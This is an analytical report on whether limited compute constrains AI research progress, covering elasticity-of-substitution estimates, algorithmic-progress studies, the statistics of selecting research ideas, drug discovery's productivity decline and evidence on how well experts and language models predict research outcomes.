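research effort = (½ × compute^r + ½ × labour^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

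Suppose a laboratory starts with one unit of compute and one of labour, which gives one unit of research effort. It then hires until it has ten times the labour, with the same compute. If σ is 0.5, r is −1. Half of 1 plus half of one tenth is 0.55, and raising that to the power −1 gives an effort of 1.8. Further hiring shrinks the labour term towards zero, but the compute term remains at 0.5, so effort stays below 2. If σ is 1, effort is the square root of compute times the square root of labour, and the tenfold increase in labour raises it 3.2-fold.

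| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 100 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | none |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | none |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |

Staff and compute enter the formula in the same way, so the same table shows the effect of buying ten or a hundred times the compute without adding staff. In every row, increasing both staff and compute tenfold increases the effort tenfold.

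Any σ below 1 produces a ceiling, which is the bottleneck claim in mathematical form. With equal weights, the ceiling is 2 raised to the power σ ÷ (1 − σ), or 16 at an elasticity of 0.8 and 512 at 0.9. A small error in measuring σ can therefore make a severe bottleneck look like one that a laboratory would not notice for decades.

### Four laboratories and two answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity σ from how AI companies responded to prices. They used 27 observations, each for one company in one year, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over this period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A company that can easily substitute compute for people should have responded by buying much more compute per employee. If pay doubles relative to the price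 of compute, a company that minimizes its costs keeps the same compute per employee when σ is 0, doubles it when σ is 1, and increases it sixfold when σ is 2.58.

The estimate was 2.58, which would mean that compute and labour are very good substitutes, and that a laboratory short of one can make much of the same progress by using more of the other.

Whitfill and Wu then changed the definition of the compute input to allow for the possibility that useful experiments must grow with the largest models. The new input is research compute divided by training compute, which measures how many experiments a laboratory can run at close to the size of the biggest training runs. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the laboratory can also run more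 of these large experiments.

In both versions, companies shifted their spending from pay towards compute, but the results differ because one uses the price of a single calculation and the other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment. A calculation became cheaper relative to pay, so the shift looks like companies substituting cheaper compute for staff. An experiment became more expensive relative to pay, because the largest models grew faster than chip prices fell, so the same shift looks like companies paying more for experiments they needed.

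Both versions estimate research compute instead of measuring it directly. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI's ratio of research to training compute spending was 1:3 in 2024 and applied it to every company in every year, so the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changes in their data. Training compute also appears on both sides of the second regression, because the research compute they are trying to explain is a third of training compute. They warn that the estimate for frontier experiments in particular could be badly wrong.

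The ratio also conflicts with Epoch AI's estimate. If 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to final runs and 90% to everything else, the ratio was 9:1, which is 27 times as high as 1:3. The conflict probably comes from different meanings of "training". OpenAI's reported $3 billion for training must have covered much more than final runs, and nobody outside the company knows exactly what it included. Whitfill and Wu, however, applied their one-third ratio to the training compute of released models.

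An error of the same size in every year would not affect the result, because the regression uses only changes. But the ratio has probably changed. It rose from about 1:1 to more than 4:1 between the two projects that Morrison and colleagues measured.

The high estimate is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated and which years are included. With a different price calculation, it falls from 2.58 to 0.89, which is slightly below 1 and would imply a ceiling, though a distant one. With data from 2020 onwards only, it is 1.49. The estimate for near-frontier experiments stays around zero or below in all these checks, but they all keep the assumed ratio. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now describe the findings as inconclusive.

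### Stretching a fixed supply of chips

In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson (2025) approached the same question by asking what researchers could do with almost unlimited labour but no more chips. He was thinking of AI systems that improve AI algorithms faster and faster on existing hardware, but much of his reasoning also applies to a laboratory that hires faster than it can buy chips.

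Davidson was answering an argument Epoch AI had based on manufacturing. One study of American factories found an elasticity of substitution of about 0.7 between workers and equipment. If AI research were similar, unlimited labour could speed it up only about sixfold. Davidson finds this implausibly low. The factory estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to equipment varied by about a factor of two, and he thinks it is very bold to extend them to increases of a thousandfold or more. The estimates also mostly cover short periods. Over longer periods, companies reorganize their work around whatever is abundant, which makes substitution easier.

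He mainly argues that research needs experiments, and that careful people can get more of them from the same chips. They can stop a run once its outcome is clear, make the code more efficient, test at a smaller size, and spend longer designing each experiment. Washing-machine factories have no equivalent of testing at a smaller size. Better algorithms also help, because doubling training efficiency lets the same chips train twice as many models of a given ability.

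Running smaller experiments could save a lot of money. If GPT-4.5's final run cost $400 million, an experiment at 1% of its size cost $4 million, and the $4.5 billion that OpenAI did not spend on final runs in 2024 would have paid for about 1,100 of them. The same money would have paid for about 11,000 experiments at 0.1% of its size. Buying enough chips to run 11,000 of the larger experiments would have cost about another $40 billion, whereas shrinking the experiments costs almost nothing, provided that the smaller ones still give the right answer.

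Sceptics doubt that better algorithms let companies run more useful experiments. If only experiments near the size of the largest models are informative, the experiments have to grow when companies use the savings from better algorithms to train larger models. Davidson replies that in this case progress should already have slowed. The largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can now run fewer experiments near that size than it could ten years ago, but algorithms have kept improving.

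A commenter on the post pointed out that this may not hold within a company. A company that used to spend $1 million on a model and now spends $100 million can still run 500 experiments at a thousandth of the model's size, as long as its budget for experiments has also grown a hundredfold. Davidson thought that training runs had grown faster than laboratories' supplies of compute, but said he wasn't confident. The number of researchers also rose over the decade, which could have made up for some of the lost experiments.

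Another commenter argued against a compute bottleneck by pointing out that compute for AI experiments had grown about 100-million-fold since AlexNet, while the number of people working on frontier research had grown perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If researchers and chips were poor substitutes, labour should have become the limit long ago and more chips should be nearly worthless, but laboratories still want more of them. Davidson agreed that this was a good argument against a low elasticity of substitution between labour and raw compute. He thought it was much weaker if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments, because their number has changed far less.

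Davidson settled on an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1, which puts the ceiling at 32 times today's pace or higher. He describes the post as thrown together quickly. His range comes from judgment and conversations with researchers, and he has no data to support it.

Some of the evidence for this sort of judgment comes from Forethought's March 2024 interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked each to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each employee and that every copy thought 30 times as fast, making 900 times as much labour, while chip supplies kept growing at their usual rate. The most cautious researcher expected three years of progress to take two years, and the most optimistic expected sixty years of progress in three.

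The substitution model can convert Forethought's summary range of 2 to 20 times into elasticities. If labour and compute have equal weights and progress speeds up in proportion to research effort, 900 times the labour gives a twofold speed-up at an elasticity of 0.5 and a twentyfold one at about 0.93. An elasticity of 1 would give a thirtyfold speed-up, so even the optimistic researchers were describing a compute bottleneck, though a mild one. The elasticity is higher than these figures if some of the shortfall comes from so many workers getting in each other's way.

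The researchers disagreed most about how much time careful work could save. Two thought that better-designed experiments would speed up the experimental part of a project by only 10% to 15%, while two others thought they would speed it up by a factor of two to five. One researcher who gave the lower estimate argued that people already choose experiments well and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could choose. Another researcher suspected that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, in which case choosing better could help a lot.

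The answers varied even more for running experiments at smaller sizes, from 5% to tenfold. One interviewee warned that some techniques fail in small models and work in large ones. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers improved GPT-3 but might not have improved GPT-2. The interviews can't settle the question, because they covered only five people from Forethought's own professional network, and the interviewers thought this sample leaned towards those who expect fast progress. But the answers do show that the main disagreement is about how often a small experiment correctly predicts whether a method will work in large models.

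### Gains that appear only at large scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides some experimental evidence on this. It sets out to explain an estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. That rate is close to the threefold yearly gain that Cunningham and colleagues use.

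Gundlach and colleagues first took a small, modern Transformer and undid its improvements one at a time, such as its optimizer or its method of tracking word order. They then measured how much more compute the altered model needed to do equally well. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Together, the improvements, including the Transformer design itself, made training about 8 times as efficient as with an LSTM, the type of network that dominated language processing before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains gives 22 times, so the improvements partly overlap. Even with generous allowances for improvements the team did not test, such as better data, the total gain for small models stayed below 100 times, less than a two-hundredth of the published estimate.

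They then trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute, from about 8-fold at an easy performance target to 29-fold at a harder one. Undoing the refinements made since 2017 barely changed how quickly performance improved with size.

If the trend holds up to the training budgets of 2023, the early Transformer is about 350 times as efficient as the LSTM at that scale. The Chinchilla correction, which changed the balance between model size and training data, multiplies efficiency by another 3.7, and all the other changes counted multiply it by 2.6, for a total gain of about 3,400 times. On a logarithmic scale, the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of that gain.

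The compute behind notable models has been growing about fourfold a year, so a developer that had stayed with the LSTM would have needed about four extra years of growth to make up a 350-fold disadvantage. This is a rough estimate of what selection added to the growth in computing power that Sutton described. But the Transformer gave that large an advantage only to developers with enormous computers. For developers with small ones, the gain from a decade of better algorithms was closer to the gain from better chips.

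A laboratory with little compute therefore benefits less from new methods and may fail to recognize the best ones. It could have seen that the Transformer was better, since the advantage showed up even in tiny models, but it could not have known from one small test that the advantage would later grow to several hundredfold while most rival improvements would stay below twofold.

An idea that lowers efficiency at small sizes would be even harder to recognize. Suppose a new design is only half as efficient as the old one in the smallest test, but its relative efficiency doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. It breaks even at 10 times the compute and is 4 times as efficient at 1,000 times. A laboratory that runs only the smallest test will drop it. One that also has the compute to run tests 10 and 100 times as large will see the improvement and have a reason to continue. Gundlach and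 colleagues raise the possibility that such algorithms exist, though they did not find one.

There are reasons to doubt the size of the effect that Gundlach and colleagues report. Their largest model had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), thousands of times fewer than GPT-3. They extend their trends to 2023 budgets, which are about a million times the compute at which the trends begin, so a small error in slope becomes a large error in the final multiple. Few people have tried to scale up LSTMs, and better settings might narrow the gap. Ho and colleagues fitted equations to results from published models and concluded that algorithms had a negligible effect on how fast performance improves with size. Their data cover far larger models, but the systems they compare differ in many ways at once, whereas Gundlach and colleagues changed one thing at a time.

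If Gundlach and colleagues are right, some measured algorithmic progress came from growing training budgets. That would weaken Davidson's argument from history, because algorithms could appear to improve at a steady pace while researchers found fewer new ones. Measured progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues describe a sequence of models that becomes 63% more efficient each year relative to the LSTM but remains twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer throughout.

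Cunningham and colleagues use two models to show how a fixed supply of chips could limit the gains from research. In the usual model, capability is algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute, so doubling efficiency doubles capability. In an extreme alternative, better algorithms help only up to the level that the available compute can exploit. If efficiency and compute both stand at 100, doubling efficiency to 200 doesn't improve capability until the laboratory gets more chips.

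They also explain the record differently. Companies expected their computers to keep growing, so they looked for algorithms that would suit larger ones and had little reason to look for others. On this account, the record reflects what researchers chose to look for and is a poor guide to what they could discover on a small budget. If the supply of chips stopped growing, laboratories would have a strong reason to look for methods that work well on the computers available to them.

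## How much is better selection of ideas worth?

A laboratory that cannot get more chips can still change which ideas it tries. Suppose it has ten ideas but only enough computing power to develop one at full size. It scores each idea, using a researcher's hunch or a small trial run, and develops the one that scores highest. The gain from this method depends on how many ideas the laboratory scores and how well the scores predict the ideas' true values.

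A standard statistical model separates the two effects. Assume that true values and scores both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and measure both in standard deviations from the average. The correlation between them, r, expresses predictive validity as a single number, which is 0 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. Part of any high score is luck, so an idea that scores s has an expected true value of only r × s. The value of the chosen idea is then, on average,

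expected value = r × expected highest of N scores

where N is the number of ideas. The highest of N scores averages 1.54 for 10 ideas, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

| Ideas scored | Expected value at r = 0.3 | Expected value at r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 1.94 |

A score that has a correlation of 0.3 with the actual value of ideas picks the better of two random ideas about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. At a correlation of 0.6, it does so about 70% of the time, and the value of the chosen idea doubles. A laboratory using the weaker score would need to choose from about 570 ideas to do as well as one using the stronger score to choose from ten. It would need about two million ideas to match the stronger score's choice from 100.

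More ideas help so little because very good ones are rare under a bell curve. Raising r by 1% always improves the result by 1%. Raising the number of ideas by 1% improves it by about 0.33% at 10 ideas, 0.14% at 100 and 0.09% at 1,000.

Multiplying the number of experiments by the share that are worthwhile and the share read correctly gave volume and selection equal weight, because it counted every useful result. Here only the best idea counts. If a laboratory can combine many improvements and has the resources to develop twice as many, scoring twice as many ideas and keeping the top tenth doubles the benefit. Both cases occur in AI research. A better optimizer and cleaner data can go into the same model, but a model usually has only one basic architecture.

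The formula doesn't support the bottleneck claim either. Going from 10 ideas to 100 raises the result by 63% whether r is 0.3 or 0.6, and adding ideas is useless only when r is zero. The formula partly supports the priority claim, but like the simple product it leaves out the resources each improvement takes. The gains from accuracy are also limited, because r cannot exceed 1. A laboratory at 0.3 can improve its results at most 3.3-fold by choosing better from the same ideas.

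### A few great ideas and more than one full test

Some ideas may be worth far more than others, as the Transformer was. Suppose that each standard deviation of quality multiplies an idea's value by 7.4, and that r now measures how well the score tracks quality. If the average idea is worth 1, the best-scored of ten ideas is worth 2.2 at r = 0.3 and 4.1 at r = 0.6. Scoring 100 ideas at r = 0.3 gives 3.9, and scoring 1,000 gives 6.0. Doubling accuracy now has the same effect as scoring about twelve times as many ideas, instead of 57 times as many. The number of ideas matters more in this case because a set of ten probably doesn't include an outstanding one for better judgment to pick.

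Errors in the scores can also be extreme. *AIRA_2*, a 2026 paper on AI agents that run machine-learning experiments, describes bugs that make a result look much better than it is. With enough ideas, the highest score may belong to the one whose bug inflates its score the most, and in that case scoring more ideas makes the choice worse.

The example so far has also assumed that the laboratory can run only one full test. Suppose instead that it scores 100 ideas, tests the ten with the highest scores at full size and keeps the best. Without advance scores, the idea it keeps would average 1.54. With them, the average is about 2.0 at r = 0.3 and 2.33 at r = 0.6, so doubling accuracy improves the result by only about a sixth. Testing the top thirty instead of the top ten gives about the same improvement. Judging ideas in advance therefore helps most when a laboratory can run very few full tests,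 as with the largest training runs.

Testing ideas one after another helps further, because each result can guide the next choice. *FML-bench* (2026) compared six AI research agents on 18 machine-learning research tasks. A simple agent that always tried to improve its best version so far nearly matched the top agent, which kept several lines of work open. The simple strategy tended to work better on tasks with many possible improvements, while broader search tended to work better where improvements were rare. A seventh agent, which broadened its search when progress stalled, beat the other six. Agents that settled early on a direction tended to finish with better results, but those that used more compute or tried more varied solutions did not. With so few agents, these are only associations, but they suggest that choosing ideas carefully before testing them matters most where improvements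 are rare and one result gives little guidance on where to look next.

### Disappointing winners

The top-scored idea usually turns out worse than its score. At r = 0.3, the top-scored of ten ideas has an average score of 1.54 and an average true value of 0.46, while the top-scored of 1,000 has averages of 3.24 and 0.97. A laboratory that screens many more ideas will therefore see its top scores rise much faster than its real results.

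*AIRA_2* cites experiments with AI agents on MLE-bench, a set of past data-science competitions in which agents can earn medals. An agent produces many entries and normally submits the one that did best on its own validation data. When researchers instead picked each agent's final entry by its true test score, medal rates rose by 9 to 13 percentage points. The whole gain came from selection, because the entries were the same. It is an upper limit on what better selection among those entries could add, because nobody can see the true scores in advance.

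*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) found the same kind of gap, which was a bigger problem for search strategies that shared less information between attempts. The paper suggests, but does not test, that the gap grows with the number of different validation methods used to score the entries, not with the number of entries. If so, an agent could safely screen more candidates by scoring them all the same way. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) examines why the gap usually stays small in ordinary machine-learning research, even though an agent that checks hundreds of models against the same validation data could end up fitting the quirks of that data.

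### Buying accuracy with compute

A laboratory can often get a better score by running a larger test. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) measured how much computing power this takes for one important decision, which text to train a language model on. The researchers trained models on 25 versions of the training data at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random starts per size. They could then check how often the data that did better in small models also did better in the largest ones.

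Tests on models with 150 million parameters identified the better of two datasets about 80% of the time, which corresponds to an r of about 0.8 if the normal model holds. One such run takes about 2% of the compute of a run with a billion parameters, so a laboratory could test all 25 datasets at the small size with less compute than one large run. Each tenfold increase in compute raised accuracy by roughly the same number of percentage points.

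This relationship creates a trade-off between testing more ideas and testing each one better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the smallest useful test identifies the better of two ideas 60% of the time, that each tenfold increase in compute per test adds ten percentage points, and that a laboratory has enough compute for 1,000 of the smallest tests.

| Ideas tested | Compute per test | r | Expected value of the winner |
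|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.59 | 1.47 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.81 | 1.24 |

The middle option is the best of the three. With ten times as much compute, the laboratory does better to keep testing 100 ideas and make each test ten times larger, which gives 2.03, than to test 1,000 ideas at the old size, which gives 1.91. In this example, buying chips improves the laboratory's selection, though an outside observer might credit the improvement to good judgment.

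Changing how small models are scored can also make predictions more accurate without more compute. Instead of counting correct answers, Magnusson and colleagues measured how much probability a model gave to the correct answer, which shows progress before the model starts getting questions right. With such measures, several well-known benchmarks became more than 80% predictable using 0.01% of the compute of the large runs. Eight more elaborate methods, which extrapolated from several model sizes, did no better for the compute they used than ranking the datasets at one size.

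Some benchmarks remained hard to predict. For BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, predictions were clearly better than chance only when the researchers used partly trained versions of the largest models. A billion parameters is also small by current standards, and choosing between datasets is a more routine decision than judging a new principle of learning. For ideas that help only in large models, a somewhat larger test may not make predictions any more accurate.

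### Cheaper screening and fewer drugs

The main historical evidence on selection comes from drug discovery, where researchers test large numbers of chemical compounds in the laboratory and take a few into trials on patients. Jack Scannell, an analyst of the industry, reports in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending fell roughly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. He and three colleagues named this trend Eroom's law in 2012, reversing the "Moore" in Moore's law.

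The tools improved over much of the same period. During the 1980s and 1990s, the number of drug-like molecules that one chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold. The cost of testing compounds against a protein fell about tenfold from the mid-1990s. Yet drug candidates in the 2010s were more likely to fail in clinical trials than those in the 1970s.

In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) proposed that companies had become faster at testing but worse at predicting. Their model resembles the one above. Each candidate has a laboratory test score and a true usefulness in patients. Both are normally distributed, and the correlation between them is the test's predictive validity. A company takes a candidate forward if its score exceeds a threshold, and the candidate succeeds if its usefulness exceeds a second threshold. Screening more candidates lets the company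 set a higher threshold for the score. If it screens 100 candidates for each one it takes forward, it can require a score 2.32 standard deviations above the average, and if it screens 1,000, it can require 3.09.

Scannell and Bosley found that when good candidates are rare, raising the correlation by 0.1 often improves the share of successes among the chosen candidates more than screening ten times as many, and can sometimes match a hundredfold increase in screening. They also compared series of tests, assuming that one candidate in ten is good and each test passes the top tenth. A single test with a correlation of 0.9 requires screening 14 candidates for every success. Two tests in a row at 0.7 require 33, and three at 0.6 require 70. Adding a test can even lower the success rate if its results agree closely with those of an earlier test but poorly with outcomes in patients.

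The value of accuracy relative to volume depends on how much a company already screens. The figures below come from the model, assuming that one candidate in 100 is good and the starting correlation is 0.5.

| Candidates screened per choice | Success rate | With correlation raised to 0.6 | With ten times the screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13% | 19% | 23% |
| 100,000 | 46% | 67% | 57% |

More screening helps more when choosing among 100 candidates, while better prediction helps more when choosing among 100,000. The second case fits drug companies, which have screened millions of compounds. AI laboratories that test ideas in the hundreds or low thousands are closer to the first. For example, OpenAI's 2024 budget would have paid for only about 1,100 experiments at 1% of the size of GPT-4.5.

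*DrugGym*, a simulation of drug development, shows how much scoring more candidates can help when few are scored to begin with. With a budget for making 200 molecules and no advance scoring, a programme succeeded 7% of the time. When a computer model scored 20 molecules for each one made, with no change in the score's accuracy, the success rate rose to 73%. This is compatible with Scannell and Bosley's model, in which the first few candidates scored bring the largest gain.

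### Did worse prediction cause the decline?

Scannell and Bosley suggest why prediction might have got worse. Good laboratory models of a disease lead to good drugs. When the patents expire, those drugs become cheap, new competitors find it hard to earn money, and companies move to diseases whose laboratory models are poor. Because the poor models never produce a cure, researchers keep using them. This differs from the usual explanation that the easy discoveries have already been made, since ideas for treatments can be as plentiful as ever while the tests used to choose among them get worse.

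*Predictive validity in drug discovery*, by Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, gives examples of the value of better selection. Around 1930, researchers who tested a few hundred compounds in living animals found more useful antibacterial drugs than companies did around 2000 by testing some 10 million against isolated bacterial targets. The earlier researchers had an advantage, however, because most antibacterial drugs had yet to be discovered. Hepatitis C is a cleaner example, because researchers could not practically develop drugs that attack the virus directly until someone found a way to make its genetic material copy itself reliably in cell cultures. Human genetic evidence also helps researchers select drug projects, since those it supports are about twice as likely to succeed.

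Nobody has measured how predictive validity changed over those sixty years, so the proposed decline is mostly an inference from the fall in output. Measuring it is hard because companies test only the chosen candidates in patients and never learn which rejected ones would have worked. Scannell and colleagues add that many projects end for reasons unrelated to the quality of the tests, and that it would take hundreds of candidates to tell a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.7 with confidence. Scannell now says that the growing stock of cheap, effective drugs is arguably the largest cause of the fall in output. Poor prediction is partly a consequence of that growing stock, but companies would have less reason to develop new drugs for well-treated diseases even if their tests were perfect.

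The normal distribution is a further simplification. Scannell and Bosley tried other distributions and got results that were "sometimes identical, often similar, but sometimes predictably different". A few real drugs, such as the vaccines against COVID-19, are worth vastly more than most. The model measures the share of candidates that succeed, so finding one of these counts no more than any other success.

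### From drugs to machine learning

Machine-learning researchers can find out much sooner than drug researchers whether their tests are good guides. Scannell and colleagues note that a drug company may wait years or decades to learn this about a laboratory test. An AI laboratory can often compare a small run with a larger one within weeks. It can also bring the test closer to the full-scale run by making it larger, whereas a drug company can't make a mouse steadily more like a patient by spending more. Predictive validity should therefore be easier to measure and improve in machine learning.

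The incentives may also differ. *Useful Fictions or Distorting Frames* (Shaywitz, 2026) discusses an interview in which Scannell says that academic scientists get little credit for the slow work of checking whether a disease model resembles the human disease. Drug companies hesitate to pay for this work because a proven model soon helps their competitors too. An AI laboratory has a stronger reason to invest in its testing methods because it can keep them private and use them on every later AI model. But outside researchers then can't use them, and several laboratories may pay to develop the same ones.

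Even with fast feedback, a laboratory that scales up only the ideas that did well in small tests learns when a promising idea fails, but not which rejected ideas would have succeeded. Magnusson and colleagues avoided this problem by training their largest models on all 25 datasets, including those that looked poor. A laboratory could also address it by scaling up a few rejected ideas chosen at random. This is affordable at a billion parameters, but few companies would pay for a run the size of GPT-4.5's to try an idea that had already failed their tests.

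## Can anyone tell in advance which ideas will work?

A laboratory's gain from selection depends on r, the correlation between a judgment made in advance and an idea's true value. For a routine choice such as training data, small training runs can raise r to about 0.8. But somebody still has to decide which ideas get a small run, usually from a written description and their own experience. Several studies have measured how accurate these judgments are.

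### Picking the better of two ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, measured how well research results can be predicted. Each item describes two methods with the same goal, such as two ways of getting a language model to ignore its safety training. The task is to pick the one that scored better on most of a set of benchmarks. They took the methods and results from conference papers and paired only methods compared in the same paper. They collected 6,000 older pairs for training a prediction system and 1,585 newer ones for testing it. Every test pair includes an idea published after the tested models' knowledge cutoff.

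Twenty-five researchers in language processing, who had published an average of 19 papers each, took a short version of the test with 45 pairs from their own specialities. Five of them judged each pair, spending about nine minutes on it. Their majority vote was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%). Counting only the best person on each topic, chosen after the results were in, gives 60%. The experts also hardly agreed with one another. They sided with their own majority 75% of the time, compared with 69% for five people tossing coins.

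With only 45 pairs, the experts' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 35% to 63%. The upper end corresponds to an r of about 0.4, so the result rules out excellent but not moderate judgment. The quiz was also harder than many of the choices a laboratory makes between ideas, because both ideas in a pair had been good enough to appear in a paper. People who cannot rank two publishable ideas may still recognize a bad one.

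A language model did better after training. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the 6,000 older pairs and let it consult summaries of earlier papers. It got 64.4% of the experts' 45 pairs right and 77% of the full test.

Untrained models scored around 50%, which Wen and colleagues describe as no better than guessing. However, they asked the models every question twice, with the order of the two ideas swapped, and gave credit only if both answers were right. Guessing at random each time would score 25%, so the untrained models had some ability to tell good ideas from bad, though their answers often depended on the order of the ideas.

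Researchers seldom publish a new method that loses to the old ones, so a system could score well just by recognizing which method is the paper's own. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found that their system was about as accurate when the older idea had won. They also tried it on 35 unpublished ideas that researchers had each spent about 100 hours implementing. In 33 comparisons between a new idea and a standard method, the system got 21 right (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve. Wen and colleagues do not report how well a simple rule, such as always picking the standard method, would have done.

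More recent models can predict some outcomes without special training. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked five models how much each of 269 changes would raise or lower the score on eight old data-science competitions. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the direction correctly for 82% of the changes, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.7 with the real results, compared with 0.36 for the weakest model. All five underestimated the effects of the big changes.

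This test was easier partly because the models saw the exact code of each change. Half of the changes were also meant to make the score worse, so good and bad ideas probably differed more in quality than those on a laboratory's real list. Accuracy varied widely by competition, with Claude Opus 5.5's squared correlation ranging from 0.39 to 0.94. No people took the test. The result is good evidence that models can anticipate the effect of ordinary engineering choices, but little evidence about whether they can judge new principles of learning.

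Models seem worse at choosing among their own experiments. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, had models propose five experiments based on a recent paper and rank them. The top-ranked experiment was the most valuable 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick, but the first experiment the model wrote down was the most valuable about as often. Three AI models judged the value, and two of them had also proposed experiments.

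### Scores before and after the work

The 35 unpublished ideas came from a project that also tested whether expert opinion of an idea holds up once the results are in. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) started with proposals that experts had scored from 1 to 10, some written by people and the rest by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model. Forty-three researchers each carried out one randomly assigned idea and wrote a short paper about it. Reviewers then scored the finished work without knowing whether a person or the model had proposed the idea.

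| Average score | Human ideas, before | AI ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 6.00 | 4.78 | 4.13 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 5.65 | 4.48 | 3.90 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 5.38 | 3.97 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas at first but lower at the end. With only 43 ideas, the final human lead could be due to chance, but the AI scores fell much further than the human scores, and that difference is too large to be chance. Anyone who had used the first scores to choose between the groups would have favoured the AI ideas without getting better results.

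Within each group, the scores given before the work were also poor predictors of the scores given after it. The correlation between an idea's overall scores before and after was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas, and for excitement about the AI ideas it was −0.32. With only about 20 ideas in each group, the true correlation between overall scores could be as high as about 0.6 for the human ideas and 0.3 for the AI ideas. The later scores are also opinions, and noise in them makes the earlier scores look less accurate than they were.

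Reviewers' comments suggest why they misjudged the proposals. When they read a proposal, they tended to assume that the method would work and asked how interesting it would be if it did. One reviewer admitted that the outcome was "pretty hard to predict". Once they had results, almost all reviewers considered how well the method performed, and they noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs that nobody had mentioned before. Six AI proposals had included studies with human raters, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. Leaving those six out did not change the conclusions. All the ideas were for prompting language models, so they were small projects and not attempts at a new architecture.

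### What grant scores predict

Panels of scientists score grant applications before the research takes place, which allows a much larger test. The economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) studied more than 130,000 grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awarded between 1980 and 2008. Each application receives a percentile score that ranks it against others the same panel reviewed, and a lower score is better. They compared grants from the same field and year, and adjusted for the applicant's earlier publications, grants and institution so that panels got no credit for simply recognizing successful scientists.

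Applications that reviewers scored about ten points worse were associated with 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact papers and 14% fewer patents. The relationship was strongest among applications with the very best scores. The economist Lars Lefgren told Science News, in *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research*, that reviewers "do on average have a clue".

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same data. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, since the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Among these, the score accounted for about 1% of the variation in citations (r of about 0.09). If one grant came from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, choosing the one with the better score would pick the more-cited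 grant 54% of the time. Of the grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% never produced a cited paper.

The two findings are compatible. Citations vary so much that a score can leave 99% of the variation unexplained and still be worth using. In Fang and colleagues' data, each one-point improvement in percentile score went with 9.6 more citations. Funding the best-scored of every ten such grants, instead of one at random, would add about 80 citations per grant, compared with an average of 291 per grant in Li and Agha's data. The reviewers' judgment may not explain all of this difference. Fang and colleagues point out that scientists now cite more papers than they used to and that funding now requires better scores, so newer grants would have both better scores and more citations even if the scores were useless.

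Neither analysis includes rejected proposals, because nobody knows what they would have produced with the money. Leaving them out makes the panels look worse at predicting results than they are. If scores and results are jointly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.5 across all applications shrinks to about 0.26 among the best-scored fifth, because those applications have similar scores. By the same calculation, a correlation of 0.09 in that fifth suggests about 0.2 across all applications. That is still low, and it depends on the rejected proposals following the same pattern as the funded ones.

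### Two committees, one pile of papers

Reviewers at AI conferences have an easier job, since the results are already in the paper. In 2014, the organizers of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, sent about 10% of submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. Committees that accepted papers at random, at the conference's usual rate, would have disagreed on 36%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

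NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021. The committees disagreed on 23% of papers, compared with about 35% for random decisions, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023). Decisions were about as consistent as in the earlier experiment, although the conference had grown much larger.

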